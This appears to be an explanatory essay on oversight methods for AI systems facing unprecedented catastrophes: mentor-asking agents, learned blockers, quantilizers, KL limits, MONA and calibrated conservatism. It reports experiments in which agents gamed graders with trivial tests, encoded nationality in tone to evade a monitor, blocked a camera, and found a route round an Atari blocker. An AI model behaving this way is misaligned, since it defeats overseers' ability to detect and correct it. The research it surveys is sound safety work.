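In the proof, the gloomy world-model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one until E happens, so no observation before then can favor the true model over it. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model probably stays in the set the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something with a better worst case or, if nothing has one, ask the mentor. So if E ever happens, the mentor probably chose the action that first caused it. Nobody has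 to describe E to the agent or even think of it, because the gloomy model is already among the agent's hypotheses.

The questions become rare because the agent learns. The world-models it considers plausible gradually come to predict the consequences of its own policy accurately, and those of the mentor's policy too if it keeps asking. Its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and its worst-case estimate becomes accurate. Asking then seldom offers an improvement larger than the random margin, so the probability of asking approaches zero.

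This result is impressive because it derives the premise that a person chooses every first instead of assuming it. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period with the mentor in charge would help, because it would make the true world-model more probable and so raise w. However, w will usually be smaller for events that are harder to describe. Because the right β depends on the event, a developer can't calculate it for an event they can't name.

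The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's world-models, and that a program could recognize E within the computing limits that define those models. The result that the agent's questions become rare assumes that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's mentor-models, and it sets no limit on how many questions the agent asks before then. Most importantly, nobody can run the agent except with a very simple set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal that practical systems might approximate, but the approximations may not keep the guarantee.

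Some strong assumption is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general a learning algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their standard is demanding because it multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.99% safe per round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. They also proved that the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the basic idea, which is to act when the situation closely resembles earlier ones that the agent asked about, and to ask otherwise.

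All of these results compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe through ignorance, as the refrigerator makers might have, the results don't guarantee that the agent would avoid it.

### Blocking dangerous actions

People can also let the AI system choose its actions and step in only when it is about to do something catastrophic. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this with agents learning to play Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent tried a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

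Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers picked outcomes to stand in for one:

| Game | "Catastrophe" | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them reduced their number but never stopped them. In Pong, after staying away from the bottom of the screen for long enough, the agent seemed to forget the penalty for going there and had to learn it again. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

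Road Runner was harder because a well-timed death let the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it scored more points than on Level 2. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably failed because that position looked different from its training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

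These were favorable conditions. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, so the person watching didn't need to be good at the game or understand long chains of consequences. Two of the researchers did the watching themselves.

Even so, the method would be expensive to extend. Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost as

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed to train the blocker

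For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was new and often attempted catastrophes, but once it had learned to avoid them, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations. Training the same blocker at that rate would take 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimated time was at least a year. The blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is safer, and agents in a real application would presumably be fairly safe already.

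The formula also shows why a learned blocker is a weak defense against unprecedented events. The Pong blocker needed 120 attempts at one very simple catastrophe to learn from. If an agent first attempts a new kind of catastrophe after the person has left, the blocker has no examples of it. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that when new situations arise late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or something has to detect the new situation and bring the person back. According to the 2017 paper, such a detector must never miss a new catastrophe, which is close to the problem the blocker was meant to solve.

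Newer systems delegate more of the work to AI. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second AI agent oversees robots learning in the real world. It learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, and a person can still take over as a safety backstop. This requires less human attention, but protection against unprecedented harm depends on that person noticing the danger in time.

### Originating an action and approving one

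Suppose an engineer runs the cooling system of a chemical plant. One sequence of twelve valve changes, each harmless by itself, would leave a reactor without enough cooling on the next hot day. The engineer doesn't know this. Working alone, the engineer will almost certainly never carry out that sequence, because there are billions of others and the engineer has no reason to pick this one.

Suppose an AI system looks for ways to save energy and proposes that same sequence, which saves energy by reducing cooling. The engineer checks each change, finds nothing wrong and approves the sequence. The engineer has the same knowledge and good intentions in both cases. The complexity of the failure keeps people from stumbling into it when they come up with the actions themselves, but it also keeps them from seeing the failure when they approve an AI's proposals.

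Cohen and Hutter make this point in the 2020 paper when they discuss methods like blocking. They write that we might trust a mentor never to wander into a complicated failure, but the mentor might still not recognize the actions that lead to one. Their own agent avoids this problem because the mentor picks the action instead of judging the agent's choice. The theorem is therefore a poor justification for AI systems that ask permission. If the agent showed the mentor its preferred action and the mentor usually agreed, the mentor would still formally be choosing, but the mentor's good record when acting alone would no longer be a reason to expect safe choices.

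Many real arrangements fall between the two. The engineer might ask the AI to reduce energy use and let it choose the valves, or might pick one of ten plans the AI has drawn up. The deciding factor is who came up with the harmful part, which in both cases was the AI, even though a person set the goal or made the final choice.

A person can even originate the final action without being responsible for most of what led to it. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5, so the pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased. E would be unlikely ever to happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually when the agent makes some of them. The safety theorem implies that,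 for β close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that brings the observer to 99% certainty. The agent's earlier choices supplied most of the evidence of bias, but the theorem applies only to the last choice. The guarantee that only the mentor causes an event first therefore offers limited protection against harm that builds up gradually.

Human approval helps prevent harms that people can foresee. Saunders says in the interview that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. A driving instructor, for example, can brake for a pedestrian without planning the route. In the Atari games, the people watching could see the danger on the screen and stop it without knowing how to win. Approval is less effective when harmful actions look fine on inspection, as persuasive wrong answers did to the reviewers in earlier experiments.

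A developer could get the protection that comes from people originating the plans by letting an AI system carry out only plans that people had devised in detail. The engineer's plant would be about as safe as it was before. But it would miss every energy saving the engineer hadn't thought of, and finding those savings was the reason for using the AI.

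## Whether the protection survives optimization

Few developers stop at imitation, because they want systems that do better than people. In RLHF, they start with the imitator as a base policy and train it towards high reward, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moves from where it started. They can also leave the base policy unchanged, generate many outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Either way, they search for high-scoring outputs among those the base policy might produce, and the search may turn up a harmful one that the base policy would almost never choose by itself. Optimization is therefore most likely to break the premise that the trained system stays within what people have chosen.

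### How much a search can increase a risk

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a search method with a built-in limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what people would do. With q = 100%, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action.

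Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes out the limit. If the base distribution gives an action a probability of D(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability of

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

because it discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does, and adding these up, shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Nobody has to measure the harm or even think of it for this to hold, which makes the result relevant to unprecedented events.

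Suppose that people making a certain decision would cause a disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% can raise that risk to one in 10,000 at most. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would cause one disaster on average, with a 63% chance of at least one if the decisions are independent. People making the same decisions would have a 1% chance. The quantilizer's risk is this high only in the worst case, when all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%. If harm had nothing to do with the score, the risk would stay at one in a million.

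Picking the best of n samples has a similar limit. A harmful output can win only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times what it was under the base policy. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), its KL divergence from the base policy is at most

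log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 3.6 for n = 100, using natural logarithms (the unit is then called a nat). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with the exact divergence, which can level off while the formula keeps rising.

The reverse does not hold. A policy within 3.6 nats of the base policy can be far more dangerous than best-of-100, because KL divergence is an average and a policy can use up its whole allowance on one rare outcome. Suppose that the base policy causes a disaster with probability p, and that the new policy causes it with probability P but otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

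P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a harmful action before optimization. Optimization can raise that chance to about 31% before the KL divergence from the original model exceeds 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 sampling, which stays within the same limit, can raise it to at most one in 10,000, because it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely. Limiting KL divergence therefore protects much less against rare harms than limiting how many times more likely any single action can become.

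Quantilizers have done reasonably well in small experiments. Carey tested them in three simple environments where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned forward. An agent trained only for the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than such agents in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey had to estimate the human distribution from recorded attempts (380 to 3,835 per task), which adds error that the theory leaves out.

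### Useful actions that people almost never take

The main objection to quantilizers is that the same limit applies to good surprises. If the task is to stack blocks, one of the best 1% of human attempts is probably good enough. But people would, almost by definition, hardly ever come up with a cure for a cancer that nobody can treat. Suppose an engineer would propose a certain energy-saving plan once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer will choose it often only if q is close to one in a billion. The bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 1,000, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

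Quantilizers can still be useful for new work. If people would find a good plan once in 1,000 attempts and a disastrous one once in a billion, then q = 0.1% could make the good plan common with at most a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. Whether this works depends on how rare disasters are compared with useful plans, and nobody has the data to estimate that for a really new task.

The protection can also be weaker on long tasks. If a quantilizer with q = 1% makes ten decisions in a row, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters when actions are dangerous only in combination, as the valve changes in the chemical plant were. A developer can keep the factor at 100 by ranking complete plans and drawing once from the top 1%, but the system then has much less room to improve on people. According to MIRI, Taylor also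 found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### When the base policy is only an imitation of people

All these limits compare the optimized system with its base policy. In practice, the base policy only predicts what people would do, and it may give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen and colleagues study this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

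They begin with a case that has only two outcomes, pressing a button or not pressing it, and people never press it. The imitator has seen a limited number of examples, so it gives pressing the button a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of people's behavior from its predictions is only 0.001, which makes it an excellent imitator by the usual measure. If the optimized policy is identical to the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes presses the button, which people never do.

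The example works because KL divergence is asymmetric. Training heavily penalizes an imitator for giving a very low probability to something people did, but hardly penalizes it for giving a small probability to something they never do. If pressing the button earned a high reward, a policy could press it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats.

More examples will reduce that 0.1% as long as the situation stays familiar. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator has no examples of what people do. A careful imitator should then keep an open mind, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this gives the optimizer an opening. Their imitator, ξ, considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be an event that happens for the first time, and let h be the history up to that point. For any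 level of expected reward v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

with the divergence measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). K is the length of the shortest program that describes or computes something, and U is the reward function. The third term covers a number the program needs, v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The constant d covers the remaining code and is small. The way people behave does not appear in the formula.

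The proof resembles the one for the pessimistic agent, which used a pessimistic world-model that matched reality until E happened. For each program that predicts people, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until E and then pursues reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. No evidence before E can change this ratio, so the imitator still gives reward-seeking at least that much weight when E happens. A policy that then pursues reward has a divergence of at most Δ bits. The pessimistic agent was cautious because it had a hypothesis that no evidence could rule out, but here such a hypothesis creates a loophole in the protection.

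If the addition takes 100 bits, switching from imitating people to pursuing reward uses at most 69 nats over the system's whole life. A limit averaging 0.001 nats per word would allow 1,000 nats over a million words. The system could also imitate people perfectly until E happened and then use all the nats it was allowed.

Extra imitation data helps very little. It affects the bound mainly by using up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, each time step whose number is a power of two is unprecedented, and describing it mostly means stating the exponent. This takes about 6 bits after 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps and about 7 after 2⁸⁰, so squaring the amount of data adds roughly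 one bit. This example is artificial, but Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem has limits as a warning about real systems. Nobody can run this imitator, because it considers every possible program. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but not that training will find it. The result is alarming only if earning nearly the highest possible reward requires dangerous behavior, such as taking control of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for very capable systems with imperfect rewards.

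Changing the measure of distance does not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 1% from even a perfect imitator, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if people never take it. A limit on KL divergence from a perfect imitator at least rules out such actions.

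### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been through preference training. The model played a student in a written conversation, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

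The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty per token. They had first tried a constant penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the teacher never improved. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

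The teachers learned to give empty replies. The student then tends to reply with nothing too, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies use hardly any tokens, so many more of them fit into a conversation. The teachers used most of their budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teachers also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

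A budget of 10 nats is enough for training to turn a behavior that the base policy shows in one conversation in 22,000 into one that the trained policy always shows. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher's behavior differed more from people's than from the imitator's, as in the button example.

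GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts from the different models. The percentages are the shares of comparisons won by the less optimized model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence budget the same, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat ones. The average divergence per token had halved, so it was a misleading guide to how far the teacher had moved. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

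The experiment shows that optimization can push an imitator into a simple pattern with little penalty, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence was simple, but not because it received a high reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't confirm the link between high reward and simplicity. The conversation also involved no unprecedented event, and the only result was bad teaching.

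### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and underestimates the probability of each action by using the lowest probability that any model gives. If three models put the probability of pressing the button at 2%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probability left over after all actions are counted is the probability that it asks for help.

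If the true model of people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Any policy π is therefore at least as far from the imitator as it is from people:

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ people)

A limit on the first quantity then also limits the second. The developer can include less probable models to make it as likely as they want that the true model stays in the set. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do."

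This would restore the premise that the system stays within what people have chosen. It would also partly restore the premise that a person chooses each action the first time it is taken, because the plausible models are most likely to disagree in new situations, and a person then decides what to do. But people have to be available to answer, and the system may ask very often at first. In the extreme case, it gives every action a probability of zero and can only ask.

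The remedy is also weaker against actions people rarely take than against actions they never take. If one person in 10,000 would seize power given the chance, a policy within 3.6 nats of people in general could seize it about 47% of the time. A developer would do better to cap how much more likely the policy can make any action than it is among people.

Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal, because nobody had a practical way to approximate this kind of imitator. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a step towards it. The researchers are reluctant to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

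### Rewarding what an overseer can foresee

Another approach changes which behavior earns the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in *MONA*. They object that distance from a base policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They are also skeptical of quantilizers because the right q is hard to choose.

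In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. A system can therefore learn a long strategy that no person understands, simply because it paid off. MONA reinforces each step using only

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happened next. In the chemical plant, ordinary training would reinforce all twelve valve changes once the energy bill fell. With MONA, the engineer approves a valve change only if they can see why it should help, so training does not reward the system for assembling a sequence whose benefit the engineer doesn't understand.

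Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in the two that involved language models. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

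In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers made up the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher than this. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which the AI monitor did not notice. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

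The third was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this happen, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of games and MONA in none. The MONA agent did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of games.

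That result used a perfect overseer, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Farquhar and colleagues found that a noisy overseer could also work, though the agent then needed to plan a few steps ahead to do well. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. No agent resumed blocking the camera on a large scale, but the best of these runs did the right thing in only 11.9% of games. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps versus about a million in the original work, so they are weak evidence about what a learned overseer could achieve.

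MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The model went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its tone. Consulting a better-informed predictor carries a similar risk. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve the summary.

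This complicates the case for hindsight feedback, which made chatbots more honest in the shopping experiment by showing reviewers what happened after the advice. Hindsight exposes a single misleading answer, but it can reinforce a long strategy that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues think that feedback based on foresight, combined with other protection against misleading answers, will be safer for systems much more capable than people. For ordinary advice, where a reviewer can follow everything the chatbot did, the hindsight experiment still seems the better guide.

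MONA partly restores the premise that a person recognizes what an action leads to, because training no longer reinforces a step for a benefit that the overseer failed to predict. It doesn't improve the overseer's foresight, so the overseer can still see the benefit of a step and miss the harm. Manufacturers who adopted chlorofluorocarbons, for example, understood why they were useful but didn't foresee the damage to the ozone layer.

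The method also does not prevent harm within a single step, such as one flattering answer or one very large plan. Developers have to keep the steps small enough to judge. MONA removes the incentive to set up a later trick, but a system might still find one by accident or try to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

How much capability is lost with MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA matches or beats an expert if the overseer correctly estimates how well the expert would do after each step. In theory it can therefore improve on imitation, but it can't easily learn strategies that would surprise the overseer. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top Go players at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. Go's rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is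 a good move. But when the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may be exploiting a fault in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

A more recent method leaves training alone and limits what the system does in use. In Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score every option. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of

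U − λ · Δ

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each decision the system learns how much harm resulted, from 0 to 1, and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η · (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe decisions to cancel one harmful one, so the rate of harm settles near one in 20.

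Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 decisions, the average harm is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ_max is the value at which the system always chooses the default. The second term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough solution was the default. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution alongside a few random files from the project.

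| Method | Chosen solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but caution gave up most of the possible improvement in problems solved. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 17 percentage points more problems than the default did, while the system with a 5% target gained only 2.3 points. Caution reduced performance less in a text game with moral choices. With a 15% target, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 12.7%, down from 21.5%, and earned about the same reward as without any oversight.

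This method in effect restores the premise that the system stays within what people have chosen, but only on average. The system can depart from the trusted default as long as its departures don't cause harm too often. The method requires someone to supply a default that is actually safe and to find out fairly soon whether each decision did harm. This was easy in the software experiment because the researchers knew where the flaws were.

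Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It is even less suited to unprecedented ones, because the system becomes less cautious whenever nothing goes wrong. With the settings above, 200 safe decisions in a row would lower λ from 3 to zero, at which point the system ignores its overseers completely. It could therefore be least cautious just before the first disaster. A developer could set a minimum for λ, but couldn't tell from a record without disasters how high that minimum should be.
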